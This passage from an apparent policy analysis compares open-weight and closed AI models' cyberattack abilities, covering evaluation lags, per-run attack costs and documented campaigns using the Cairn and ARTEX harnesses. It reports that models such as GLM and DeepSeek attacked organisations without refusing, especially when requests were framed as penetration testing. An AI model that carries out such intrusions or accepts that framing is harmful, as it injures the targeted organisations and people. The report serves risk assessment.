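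This helps reconcile Irregular's failures on real targets with Provos's success in finding new vulnerabilities with GLM-5.1. Provos had his own harness and could choose what to search. A harness breaks a long job into shorter ones, which suits open-weight models, and it can check each suspected flaw automatically, but it cannot supply a skill the model lacks entirely. Tests of models alone probably understate what a security expert can do with open weights. A beginner would gain as much only if someone had published a good, easy-to-use harness.

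### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

AISI measured the open-weight lag by finding the closed model that each open-weight model most resembles and counting the months between their releases. Its main evidence is a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as vulnerability research, exploitation and cryptography. AISI rates 18 as suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts with at least ten years' experience. Each model gets five attempts at each task.

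Other testers found longer lags, partly because they measured different things. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4-Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the frontier, according to Signal and Syntax (2026). However, that figure also covers subjects other than cybersecurity.

| Tester and subject | Open-weight model | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
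| AISI, short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, whole attack | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, whole attack | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Irregular, whole attacks | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.2 | About 8 months |

The two institutes agree on GLM-5.2's cyber skills, and most of the remaining disagreement comes from the difference between short and long tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse in the cyber range than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading cyber model even when it was new. AISI's headline estimate of four to seven months therefore understates V4-Pro's lag in whole attacks. The last row is an inference from Irregular's remark that GLM-5.3 followed a progression that began in closed models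 with GPT-5.2, in December 2025. A lag of four or five months seems a fair estimate for short tasks and exploit writing, and seven or eight for whole attacks.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI, a safety non-profit, also placed GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7. SaferAI's evaluation covered biology as well as cyberattacks, and GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. The estimate supports the general picture but is too imprecise to distinguish a four-month lag from a seven-month one.

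AISI's older estimate, for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, was six to ten months, so the lag has shortened. The difference in ability may not have shrunk, because closed models have been improving quickly. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). At that rate, a model four to seven months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, which would make the difference larger.

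Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) puts the lag of open-weight models at four to six months and expects some with skills like GPT-6 Astra's during 2027. Astra came out in September 2026, so that lag would mean January to March 2027. For whole attacks, a lag of eight months would mean May. Both estimates assume that the lag stays the same, and AISI says it cannot predict whether it will.

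### What a thousand cheap runs would buy

Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. AISI used the developers' advertised prices to estimate the cost of a 100-million-token attempt at "The Last Ones". The last column multiplies that cost by 1,000 to represent a hypothetical gang making one such attempt against each of 1,000 organisations.

| Model | One run | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | About $85 | $85,000 |
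| GLM-5.2 | About $46 | $46,000 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $1,190 |

On short tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight V4-Pro cost $0.28. GLM-5.2 got about as far through the range as Opus 4.5 for roughly half the price. A gang that ran an open-weight model on rented machines might pay more or less than these prices.

A $1.19 run of V4-Pro does not achieve the same result, because the model stops earlier. If it stops because it lacks a skill needed for the next step, it will stop there every time, and the gang will spend $1,190 on 1,000 attacks that all fail to finish. If it stops because it sometimes loses track of a long plan, repeated runs can help. AISI says it cannot tell from its results which explanation is right.

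If one $46 run in ten succeeds, each success costs $460. A model that costs $1.19 per run would cost less per success if it succeeded more often than once in about 387 runs. Ten test runs are far too few to detect such a low success rate, so a very cheap model that fails all ten could still be useful to a patient attacker.

Repeating an attack is less attractive on a real network, where each failure may alert the defenders. But an unfinished attack may still be valuable to a gang with a few skilled members, who could take over where the model stops. The Vals results also suggest that cheap models have begun to get further through an attack. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with the DeepSeek model and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model, yet in the harder scenario the DeepSeek model met more than three-quarters as many objectives as the OpenAI model.

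### What the tests leave out

Several features of the tests make the models look more dangerous than they would be in practice, while others have the opposite effect.

| Feature of the tests | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| "The Last Ones" has no active defenders | Overstates success against a monitored network |
| Alerts carry no penalty | Overstates the value of noisy or repeated attempts |
| The attack starts inside the network and has an intentional route | Overstates success from start to finish |
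| "The Last Ones" contains no operational technology | Success says little about stopping pumps or power |
| No human expert helps the model | Understates what a skilled attacker could do |
| Testers do little to get the best from each open-weight model | Understates its maximum ability |
| Closed models run without some of their safeguards | Overstates how far open-weight models trail what attackers can actually use |

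The lack of defences in "The Last Ones" makes a large difference. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on it in July, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The same model failed every time on AISI's hardened network, Zero Energy, which has automated protection and no planted route, although a configuration mistake gave the models a shortcut. A model that completes "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts is therefore unlikely to get through a well-defended company's network.

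But many organisations are not well defended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports Haigh's view that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks. The utility with one part-time technician probably resembles "The Last Ones" more closely, so the absence of defenders distorts the result much less for such a target.

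AISI's seven-step range "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, and completed the much longer "The Last Ones" in six of ten. That suggests the control system was harder for the model, though a single range can't represent the variety of equipment in real plants. In its July comparison, AISI gives separate open-weight results only for "The Last Ones" and says that those on its other ranges were broadly consistent.

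UK AISI and CAISI tested the closed models with system-level safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-writing tasks. A criminal who cannot get past the safeguards on a stronger closed model may therefore get more help from an open-weight model that scores half as high.

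## Recorded attacks that used open-weight models

Since May 2026, attackers have used open-weight models against hundreds of organisations, mostly to steal data. Investigators know about many of these attacks only because the attackers left servers containing the model's settings and logs open to the internet. Most of the attackers ran the model in a harness written for penetration testing, in which a company pays people to break into its network and report the weaknesses they find.

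### From failed attacks to successful ones

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported the first well-documented case in July. A Chinese-speaking hacker gave DeepSeek a goal over the messaging app Telegram, and the model then chose targets, collected published exploits and attacked without further instructions. According to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hacker Commands DeepSeek via Telegram to Launch Autonomous Attacks* (2026), these attacks all failed because the machines lacked the settings that the exploits needed. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) reports three successful attacks, all manual. The Hacker News points out that Unit 42 also mentions 11 other machines on which the hacker ran commands, without reconciling the two counts.

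The agent accidentally published the hacker's configuration files and session logs, which leave little doubt that the model was DeepSeek. Unit 42 estimated that DeepSeek did hundreds of hours of target research in minutes, but that research did not lead to any break-ins.

In August and September, Chinese-speaking attackers used a harness called Cairn to run 25 operations against at least 19 organisations, and gained access or took data at 10 of them. They used GLM-5.2 for 13 operations, DeepSeek V4 Flash for eight and DeepSeek V4 Pro for four. The targets included semiconductor suppliers, defence organisations and human rights groups. Unit 42, which published its findings in November, believes with moderate confidence that the attackers were collecting intelligence for China. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* summarises the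 findings.

The attackers often typed little more than a domain name and a one-line goal, and the model then worked for 20 minutes to more than 50 hours. Neither GLM nor DeepSeek refused. But in at least one operation, against a semiconductor equipment supplier, the attackers gave the model network details and passwords that someone had gathered beforehand.

At a US teachers' union, Cairn's logs recorded access to more than a million member records. At an industry standards body, the attackers could log in as customers and control voting functions. They also obtained about 500 user records linked to a defence-policy programme. Unit 42 did not estimate the financial cost of any of this.

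Unit 42 concluded that the models had increased the volume of attacks but not their complexity. Most of the flaws were familiar, such as weak passwords and old vulnerabilities that already had patches. The models helped by letting one person or a small team attempt many break-ins at once, against 19 organisations within two weeks. Nobody knows how much they helped, because it is unclear how many of the 10 victims the same person or team would have breached by hand.

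These results also show that a model can be useful to attackers long before it can complete a difficult cyber range. GLM-5.2 had solved none of Irregular's multistage scenarios, yet the attackers chose it for more than half of their operations. An intruder who finds a database behind a weak password can copy it without completing a 32-step route through the network.

Other groups have used Cairn too. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) describes a Chinese-linked attacker, found by Amazon, who gave the agents a list of university addresses in East Asia and told them to break in. They failed for nearly a day, then discovered a zero-day in a medical imaging program and used it to gain a foothold. The operator stepped in for one session to direct them towards a second university. This attack is an exception to the pattern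 of old flaws, although a specialised research program has probably had less scrutiny than a widely used web browser. The article does not name the model.

The security company NorForge found a less selective group that had run more than 1,100 attack projects with Cairn, mostly against American, Japanese and Australian targets. Across the Cairn installations NorForge found, about one task in ten reached its goal, and successful tasks took just under 23 hours on average. Attackers can tolerate a 90% failure rate when each attempt costs only a few dollars.

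### ARTEX and the dominance of DeepSeek

A Chinese engineer published a second harness, ARTEX, in the summer of 2026 and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that copies and a commercial edition remain available. Withdrawing a harness, like withdrawing a model's weights, does not remove existing copies.

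The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November. The alert, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, covers attacks since August on organisations in finance, government, defence, energy, health care, telecommunications and several other sectors. The FBI warned that people "with minimal technical expertise" could use ARTEX to run complex operations against many targets at once. Chinese models, predominantly DeepSeek's Flash models, were the most common on the attackers' installations that investigators examined. The FBI attributed their popularity to their capabilities, low cost and "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing".

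Attackers can get all three of those advantages from a hosted service without downloading any weights. The FBI's evidence comes from installations that investigators could find, including some of the more than 1,600 consoles visible on the internet. More careful attackers, who hid theirs, may prefer other models.

#### The ConnectWise compromise

The best-known ARTEX attack is weak evidence about open-weight models. ConnectWise sells software to companies that manage other companies' computers, and its Cloud Backup product had access to customers' Microsoft 365 accounts. In October, a group obtained the product's credentials and used them to try to sign in at more than 2,250 customers. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0940 and considers it aligned with the Chinese state.

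The FBI's statement, quoted in Yeni Şafak's *FBI warns hackers use AI-powered ARTEX framework to automate attacks*, refers only to "attempted authentication", though some accounts of the attack treat all 2,250 targets as victims. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that the security company Huntress counted more than 300 organisations with successful sign-ins. A successful sign-in doesn't prove that the intruders took anything.

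Microsoft says ARTEX can use any AI model, and it has not publicly named the one that Storm-0940 used. DeepSeek is a reasonable guess because it is so common among ARTEX users. The stolen credentials seem to have mattered more than the AI. When the same group tried to guess passwords at eight organisations, all of its more than 151,000 attempts failed. Tom's Hardware says it is uncertain how the group got the ConnectWise credentials.

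ConnectWise suspended Cloud Backup and planned to let customers start restoring data again on 26 October, about ten days after it announced the intrusion. It found no sign that the intruders had compromised the stored backups, according to Republic World's *China-Aligned Hackers Used AI Tool To Target Over 2,250 Cloud Environments Worldwide*.

#### South Korean banks and Vapor Panda

Investigators have identified the models much more firmly in two other ARTEX campaigns. The first, between late September and early October, exposed the personal data of about 67,000 customers of South Korean financial companies. The security company CrowdStrike found the attacker's settings and session histories in open directories. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* reports that, based on these files, the main model in ARTEX was DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. The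 attacker also used GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 in other sessions, and asked Anthropic's Claude for help finding buyers for the data. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker was probably one person in China who wanted money.

The campaign began about a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, so it is a small counterexample to Lambert's claim in early October that there was little public evidence of change since the release. But GLM-5.3 had only a supporting role, and the attacker might have carried out the campaign without it.

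The second, much larger campaign began on 17 October. Within 11 days, a Chinese espionage group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda had used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The group relied mostly on DeepSeek, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) lists foreign ministries, American defence and nuclear companies, and telecommunications providers among the targets.

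In its report, CrowdStrike confirmed that the intruders had been active inside nine organisations. It told the news site CyberScoop that they had compromised about 140, but that figure includes cases in which it had only moderate confidence. The success rate of these attacks could therefore be anywhere from under 5% to about 70%, and the nine confirmed cases are the safer figure.

People did more of the work here than in the Cairn operations. Transcripts show the operator giving instructions at decision points, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). For an attack on a Greek government body, the operator supplied login material leaked in 2022 and 2024, which the agents used to read mailboxes and reach the internal network. Proto Thema's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυνβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ* links this intrusion to a known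 breach of Greece's foreign ministry, though CrowdStrike has not named the victim.

Experts disagree about this campaign's significance. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said a person at a keyboard typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, whereas ARTEX could exceed 1,500. He told Korean reporters that the group was already sophisticated, and that AI had let it target hundreds of organisations at once. In iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group calls the campaign a warning shot from unsophisticated hackers and says there is no evidence yet of hacking without a human in the loop.

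Meyers and Nambiar could both be right about the uplift. A group with old passwords and a list of 200 targets gains a great deal from an assistant that can work nonstop, even if it provides no new techniques, but an intruder who wants to shut down a power station gains much less.

### Downloaded weights, hosted services and stolen keys

An attack that used an open-weight model may not have depended on the weights being open. DeepSeek and Z.ai both sell access to their models, and a criminal who pays for that service, as a customer of a closed model would, could keep using it even if the weights were withheld.

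| How the attacker reaches the model | Recorded example | What withholding the weights would do |
|---|---|---|
| Runs downloaded weights on machines the attacker controls | Possibly Vapor Panda | Prevent it |
| Uses the developer's own service | The DeepSeek campaign reported in July | Nothing, unless the developer also stops abusive customers |
| Uses another company's hosted copy | None identified | Prevent it, unless the developer licenses the weights to that company |
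| Uses stolen keys, or models in a victim's account | The key thefts that Amazon found | Nothing, if the keys belong to a service that would still exist |

Forkast reports that the hacker in the July case used DeepSeek directly through its API. The attack would therefore have been possible even if the developer had kept the weights private. Forkast thinks the hacker chose DeepSeek because Western services blocked offensive requests. Unit 42's evidence for this is weaker, since it found only limited tests of Western tools, which it interpreted as a comparison of available products.

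The closest case to a documented attack with downloaded weights involves Vapor Panda. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* reports that the group may have cut its costs by running models in its own computing environment. In one intrusion, ARTEX's planning agents processed about 1.4 billion tokens. AISI's tests with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about $1.19 per 100 million tokens. At that rate the whole intrusion would have cost about $17, though the mix of tokens may have been different. An espionage group would hardly run its own models to save so little, and secrecy would be a better reason to do so.

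Some attackers have also run AI models at their victims' expense. According to The Vanguard USA, Amazon observed a campaign in which attackers stole keys to AI services and used them to run models that searched for more keys. Unit 42 investigated an intruder who stole a company's cloud credentials and used the company's own AI models for later stages of the attack. @IT's *2週間の侵入作業を10時間未満に圧縮 AIエージェント“フル活用”の攻撃の全貌* reports that this intruder did about two weeks' work in under ten hours.

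Investigators have not publicly established that any of these attackers ran weights they had downloaded. This may be partly because developers have no record of private use. Ding and Anderson report that DeepSeek's models are popular with hackers, but that does not show how many hackers run them privately.

The lack of confirmed downloads weakens the case for withholding weights but does not remove it. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.2 private, the Cairn attackers would have had to use Z.ai's own service or an authorised one. The company could then have looked for long sequences of break-in attempts and closed the accounts. It is unclear whether it would have done so, since GLM did not refuse any of the work.

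### The attacks on French refrigerators

In mid-October 2026, hackers turned up the temperature in refrigerators at about 700 French shops overnight, from supermarkets to butchers, spoiling food worth millions of euros. They also attacked several small hydroelectric plants. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, said the attacks on the plants had "moderate effects" and blamed the Iranian military. KJZZ's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026) reports that Iran rejected the accusation. In early November, another attack hit the refrigeration at a French blood bank, where staff had to act quickly to save blood samples.

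These attacks are closer than the data thefts to what SB 1047's supporters feared, because they damaged physical goods and reached power plants and a health service. On 12 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of the supermarket attacks, "That was a Chinese model", according to The Straits Times' *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model*. He did not name the model.

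Bessent presented no public evidence, as the Chinese state newspaper Global Times correctly objected in *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI*, though it has an obvious interest in defending Chinese models. Bessent also spoke of 150 grocery stores, far fewer than the French count. ANSSI cited clues about the attackers' computers, a link to a propaganda outlet and traces of Farsi. These support the claim about Iran but don't show whether the attackers used AI.

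US intelligence agencies could know something they have not published. Until someone produces logs, settings or at least the name of a model, the attacks should not count as evidence of what open weights make possible. Even if Bessent is right, the recorded loss is far below SB 1047's $500 million threshold. To reach it, the 700 shops would have had to lose an average of more than $700,000 each.

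### The Binance theft

Attackers stole about $6.34 billion in digital assets from Binance on 29 October, and the FBI blamed North Korea. Binance and its partners froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), leaving about $3.5 billion that they did not stop. Binance promised to cover its users' losses.

In the Binance theft, the attackers tricked an engineer with a fake job interview and took over his work computer. They then used that computer and an internal Binance AI tool to gain control of two colleagues' machines. Neither The Block nor Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) reports that the attackers used a model of their own.

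The thieves may have used an open-weight model without leaving a trace, for example to write malware or prepare the interviews. But the FBI tied the Binance theft to a group that also stole $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, before open-weight models could help much with an intrusion. Since the group could already steal on that scale, the size of the Binance theft is not evidence that it used a new model.

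### Attacks with closed models

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered the best-known attack that used a closed model. A Chinese state group, which it calls GTG-1002, used Claude against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in only a few times in each attempt. Some researchers doubt that the campaign was as autonomous or successful as Anthropic claimed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks*.

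The Cairn operations of August 2026 resembled GTG-1002 in their number of targets and division of work. They came about eleven months later, a longer lag than most tests suggest, though when a campaign is discovered depends a good deal on luck. Anthropic later wrote that GTG-1002 stood out for how its agent coordinated the attack rather than for the number of techniques it used, which agrees with what Unit 42 found in the Cairn operations.

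Attackers using closed models have done at least as much recorded harm to individual companies. Uren describes a young man in Addis Ababa who used models from Anthropic and OpenAI to break into at least 14 companies. Unit 42's Cairn case involved 10 companies and CrowdStrike confirmed nine for Vapor Panda, so attackers evidently don't need open weights to run campaigns of this size.

The attacks differ most clearly in how people discovered them. Anthropic noticed GTG-1002 in its own service, investigated for ten days and notified the affected organisations. Security companies found several of the open-weight campaigns because the attackers made mistakes, such as leaving a file server public or a control panel without a password. The recorded cases therefore probably overrepresent careless attackers, and more skilled ones may have done better unnoticed.

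### Recorded losses

Several large thefts involved AI harnesses, but public accounts do not link them to a particular open-weight model. Gambit Security found an attacker who had used Cairn and two other harnesses against online retailers. The attacker compromised at least 27 companies and stole more than 600,000 unexpired card records, according to Help Net Security. South Korean police arrested seven people who allegedly attacked more than 90 organisations and stole about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX.

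| Case | Evidence for an open-weight model | Recorded loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cairn operations, August and September | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4, identified in the attackers' system | More than a million member records and other data |
| South Korean banks | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3, identified in the attacker's files | Personal data of about 67,000 people |
| Vapor Panda | DeepSeek, identified by CrowdStrike | Government email and other confidential data |
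| ConnectWise | Model not named | Backup service suspended, then phased restoration |
| Online retailers | Model not named | More than 600,000 card records |
| South Korean gang | Model not named | About 8.2 million records |
| French refrigerators | Bessent's claim, without public evidence | Food worth millions of euros |
| Binance | None | About $6.34 billion, partly frozen |

None of the attacks with a firmly identified open-weight model has a published loss in dollars. Even a large theft of card records can fall far short of $500 million. To reach that sum, fraudsters would have to take an average of more than $830 from each of the 600,000 cards, and banks cancel many stolen cards before fraudsters can use them. Losses from espionage are harder to estimate. Semiconductor designs could be worth a great deal to a competitor, but their owner may never learn what the theft cost.

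Some attackers using open-weight models have broken into critical infrastructure. Vapor Panda compromised telecommunications companies in the United States, Belgium and the Philippines, and the South Korean attacker broke into banks. Both stole information, but there is no public record that they stopped a service or injured anyone.

*AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes an attacker who used six AI tools and a flaw that had been public for a year to steal passwords and keys from more than 400 organisations. Cimpanu's bulletin of 2 December also mentions AI attacks on Canadian government networks and an investigation into AI hacks at US federal agencies. Stolen credentials and lasting access can lead to much more expensive attacks later, so the final cost of this autumn's intrusions may take months to emerge.

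## What it takes for a cyberattack to cause $500 million of damage

Most cyberattacks cost their victims a tiny fraction of $500 million. The insurer Hiscox puts the average cost of an incident at $52,000 (Coker, 2026). IBM (2026) puts the average cost of a data breach at $4.99 million, and at $5.2 million in the energy sector. The two companies probably studied different kinds of incident. About 9,600 of Hiscox's average incidents, or 100 of IBM's, would add up to $500 million.

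Attacks on physical operations usually cost far less than $500 million. *OT Cyberattacks Cost About $1 Million* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 58% of 2,000 business and technology leaders surveyed for Claroty said a cyberattack had hit their operations in the past year. Their average loss was $1.04 million. Claroty sells protection for such systems, so it has little reason to understate the cost.

IBM also found that breaches in which attackers used AI cost $6 million on average, about $1 million more than the overall average. AI may not have caused the extra loss, since attackers who use it may choose richer targets.

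### The largest losses on record

A few attacks have cost hundreds of times more than these averages. In May and June 2017, the malware WannaCry and NotPetya spread around the world by themselves. The US government blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya. Tom Bossert, the White House's homeland security adviser at the time, said WannaCry had cost billions of dollars, and he later confirmed an estimate of $10 billion for NotPetya.

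More reliable figures cover only some victims. Britain's Department of Health estimated that WannaCry cost the National Health Service in England £92 million, or about $120 million. In a 2020 indictment, US prosecutors wrote that three NotPetya victims (a hospital group, a FedEx subsidiary and a drug manufacturer) together lost nearly $1 billion.

In May 2021, Colonial Pipeline shut down its fuel pipeline to the US East Coast for about five days after a ransomware attack on its office computers. It paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, and the Department of Justice recovered roughly half of the value. There is no official estimate of the total loss. The pipeline normally carries about 100 million gallons a day, so the shutdown delayed about 500 million gallons. The loss would have reached $500 million only if the delay cost an average of $1 a gallon. It was probably smaller, because petrol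 sold for about $3 a gallon and Colonial delivered most of the fuel later.

Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, provides technology for submitting and processing billions of insurance claims a year, according to ABC News' *UnitedHealth has a strong second quarter, but cyberattack keeps it cautious*. Witty, UnitedHealth's chief executive, told the US Senate that a ransomware group encrypted Change Healthcare's systems on 21 February 2024. The attack cost UnitedHealth $3.09 billion, including $2.2 billion for the direct response and $867 million for disrupted business, according to the company's annual results as reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *The financial toll of the Change Healthcare hack*. UnitedHealth also lent $9.03 billion to healthcare providers affected by the attack. The loans were not losses, but they suggest how much disruption the attack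 caused beyond the company's own costs.

The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit that classifies British cyber incidents, estimated that the August 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy about £1.9 billion, or roughly $2.5 billion (*Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*, Computer Weekly). Its range was £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, but the loss could be higher if the attack significantly affected operational technology (Wells, 2025).

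| Attack | Loss | Who estimated it | Critical infrastructure? | What drove the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | Billions of dollars | White House adviser | Some victims, including hospitals | Self-spreading code |
| NotPetya, 2017 | About $10 billion | White House | Some victims, including Ukrainian banks and power companies | Self-spreading code |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | $4.4 million ransom, no official total | Company | Yes | Five-day shutdown |
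| Change Healthcare, 2024 | $3.09 billion | UnitedHealth | Yes | Central supplier, long downtime |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | About $2.5 billion | CMC | Probably not | Five-week production halt |
| Binance, 2026 | $6.34 billion, partly frozen | Binance | Doubtful | Theft of digital assets |

The totals also measure different things. Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss* reports that the CMC counts interrupted business, incident response, rebuilding of IT systems and interruptions at suppliers. The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed* says JLR bears more than half of the loss, so its share alone is well above $500 million. But most of the total is lost manufacturing output, as BusinessCloud reports. SB 1047 leaves unclear whether "damage" means only the cost of repairs. If it does, the JLR attack might fall below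 the threshold. Change Healthcare's response costs would exceed it however damage is defined.

### What the attackers needed

As far as investigators have publicly reported, none of the infrastructure attacks in the table depended on a new vulnerability. Microsoft had patched the flaw that WannaCry used two months before the malware appeared. The attackers got into Colonial and Change Healthcare with stolen passwords. Models that discover zero-days therefore provide a capability that the most expensive attacks of the past decade mostly did not use.

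The hardest thing to get for self-spreading malware was a reliable exploit for software found on almost every office network. WannaCry and NotPetya both used one that the US National Security Agency had built and an anonymous group had leaked. Open-weight models have improved so quickly at ExploitBench that a model may soon be able to write such an exploit. But ExploitBench tests models on flaws in a web browser, which attackers can generally exploit only when somebody opens a page. Self-spreading malware needs a flaw it can exploit on one machine after another without anyone's help, and such flaws are rare.

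Attackers also have to be willing to lose control of what they release. NotPetya spread back into Russia and hit the state oil company Rosneft. It also left its victims no practical way to recover their files, so a criminal gang that wants ransom payments has little reason to copy it. A model could enable people who already want to cause that much destruction but lack the skill to do it, though it can't make a gang more willing.

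The difficult part of the Change Healthcare attack was getting into a company that thousands of others depended on. Cheap models could make the most difference here, because they let a gang attempt many more break-ins. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that skilled labour has been the main limit on the number of attacks and that frontier AI is removing it. Suppose one organisation in 2,000 is so central that stopping it would cost $500 million. A gang that breaks into 10 organisations at random has a 0.5% chance of hitting such an organisation, but if it breaks into 1,000, the chance rises to 39%.

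Central suppliers probably defend themselves better than the average company, though Change Healthcare left a remote-access portal without multi-factor authentication. An intruder also has to stop the supplier's service. In the ConnectWise case, the attackers signed in to systems at hundreds of its customers, but no loss on the scale of Change Healthcare's has been published.

The length of downtime depends on the victim as much as on the attacker. JLR shut down its own systems to limit the damage, according to its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025), and its British factories stopped production for five weeks. If the £1.9 billion of damage was spread evenly over that time, it came to about £54 million a day and would have reached $500 million in one week. A model might help an attacker get in and disable more systems, but the speed of recovery depends on the victim's backups, its staff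 and how much it has to rebuild. The victim's technicians can also use models to help with the recovery.

### Why physical damage took longer to prepare

On an office network, an attacker can cause a large loss by making files unreadable, and the same malware works at an insurer and a carmaker. Operational technology varies far more, so an attacker who wants to damage equipment has to know which controller runs which machine, what the normal settings are, and what the operators and safety systems will do when those settings change.

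In December 2015, hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors. They had spent at least six months inside the companies' networks, learning how the operators controlled the grid. Staff went to the substations and restored the supply by hand within about six hours. A year later, malware designed for the grid's control equipment switched off a substation near Kyiv for about an hour. US prosecutors later charged officers of Russian military intelligence over both attacks.

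These outages were serious, but their direct cost was almost certainly far below $500 million. Even if all 225,000 customers had lost power for the full six hours in 2015, the outage would have had to cost each of them about $370 an hour to reach that total.

The Triton malware, found in 2017 at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, was potentially more dangerous. It targeted the safety controllers that shut a plant down when conditions become hazardous. Without them, a fault could have led to an explosion or a release of toxic gas, but the malware twice triggered an emergency shutdown and nobody was hurt. The attackers had to understand one make of controller well enough to change how it worked, and they probably needed their own unit to practice on. The United States later charged an employee of a Russian state research institute over the attack.

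A model could shorten this kind of preparation because it can read the manuals for an unfamiliar controller in minutes and interpret diagrams that an intruder has copied. Mythos Preview sometimes succeeded in attacking AISI's simulated industrial control system. But a plant's documents are often incomplete or out of date, and some of what its engineers know was never written down. An attacker who fills those gaps by experimenting on a live plant may trigger a shutdown and reveal the intrusion, as the Triton attackers did.

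A larger attack on a grid could reach $500 million. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a state's hackers switch off about 30 substations of a major American utility at once, cutting power to around a million customers. A day-long outage would cause $500 million of damage if losses averaged $21 per customer per hour. The attackers want to cause billions of dollars of damage without making retaliation certain. Fear of retaliation may already restrain the states most capable of such an attack, and a better AI model would not remove that fear.

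### Deaths and injuries

No cyberattack has been publicly confirmed to have killed a large number of people at once. The best evidence of deaths comes from hospitals, where an attack on office computers can delay treatment. In 2025, King's College Hospital in London said that a long wait for a blood test result, caused by a ransomware attack on a laboratory company the year before, had contributed to a patient's death.

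Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay of the University of Minnesota used American hospital statistics to estimate that ransomware attacks killed between 42 and 67 patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, from 2016 to 2021. The total is close to SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, but that threshold applies to a single incident, and these deaths were spread over many attacks and six years. The estimate also leaves out patients with other insurance.

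In Claroty's survey, 40% of respondents named safety incidents or hazards among the results of their most significant operational incident, though a hazard may not injure anyone. Murray and colleagues accept that attacks on infrastructure could kill people, but they measure all harm in dollars, so their models don't estimate casualties. Triton is a reason to take the possibility of deaths seriously, but one failed attack is weak evidence of how likely a successful one is.

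### Models of AI cyber risk

Murray and colleagues, several of them from SaferAI, built nine models of different attacks, from amateur phishing to the sabotage of power utilities. They followed the six-step approach in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Each model multiplies four quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attacks each attempts per year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage from each successful attack.

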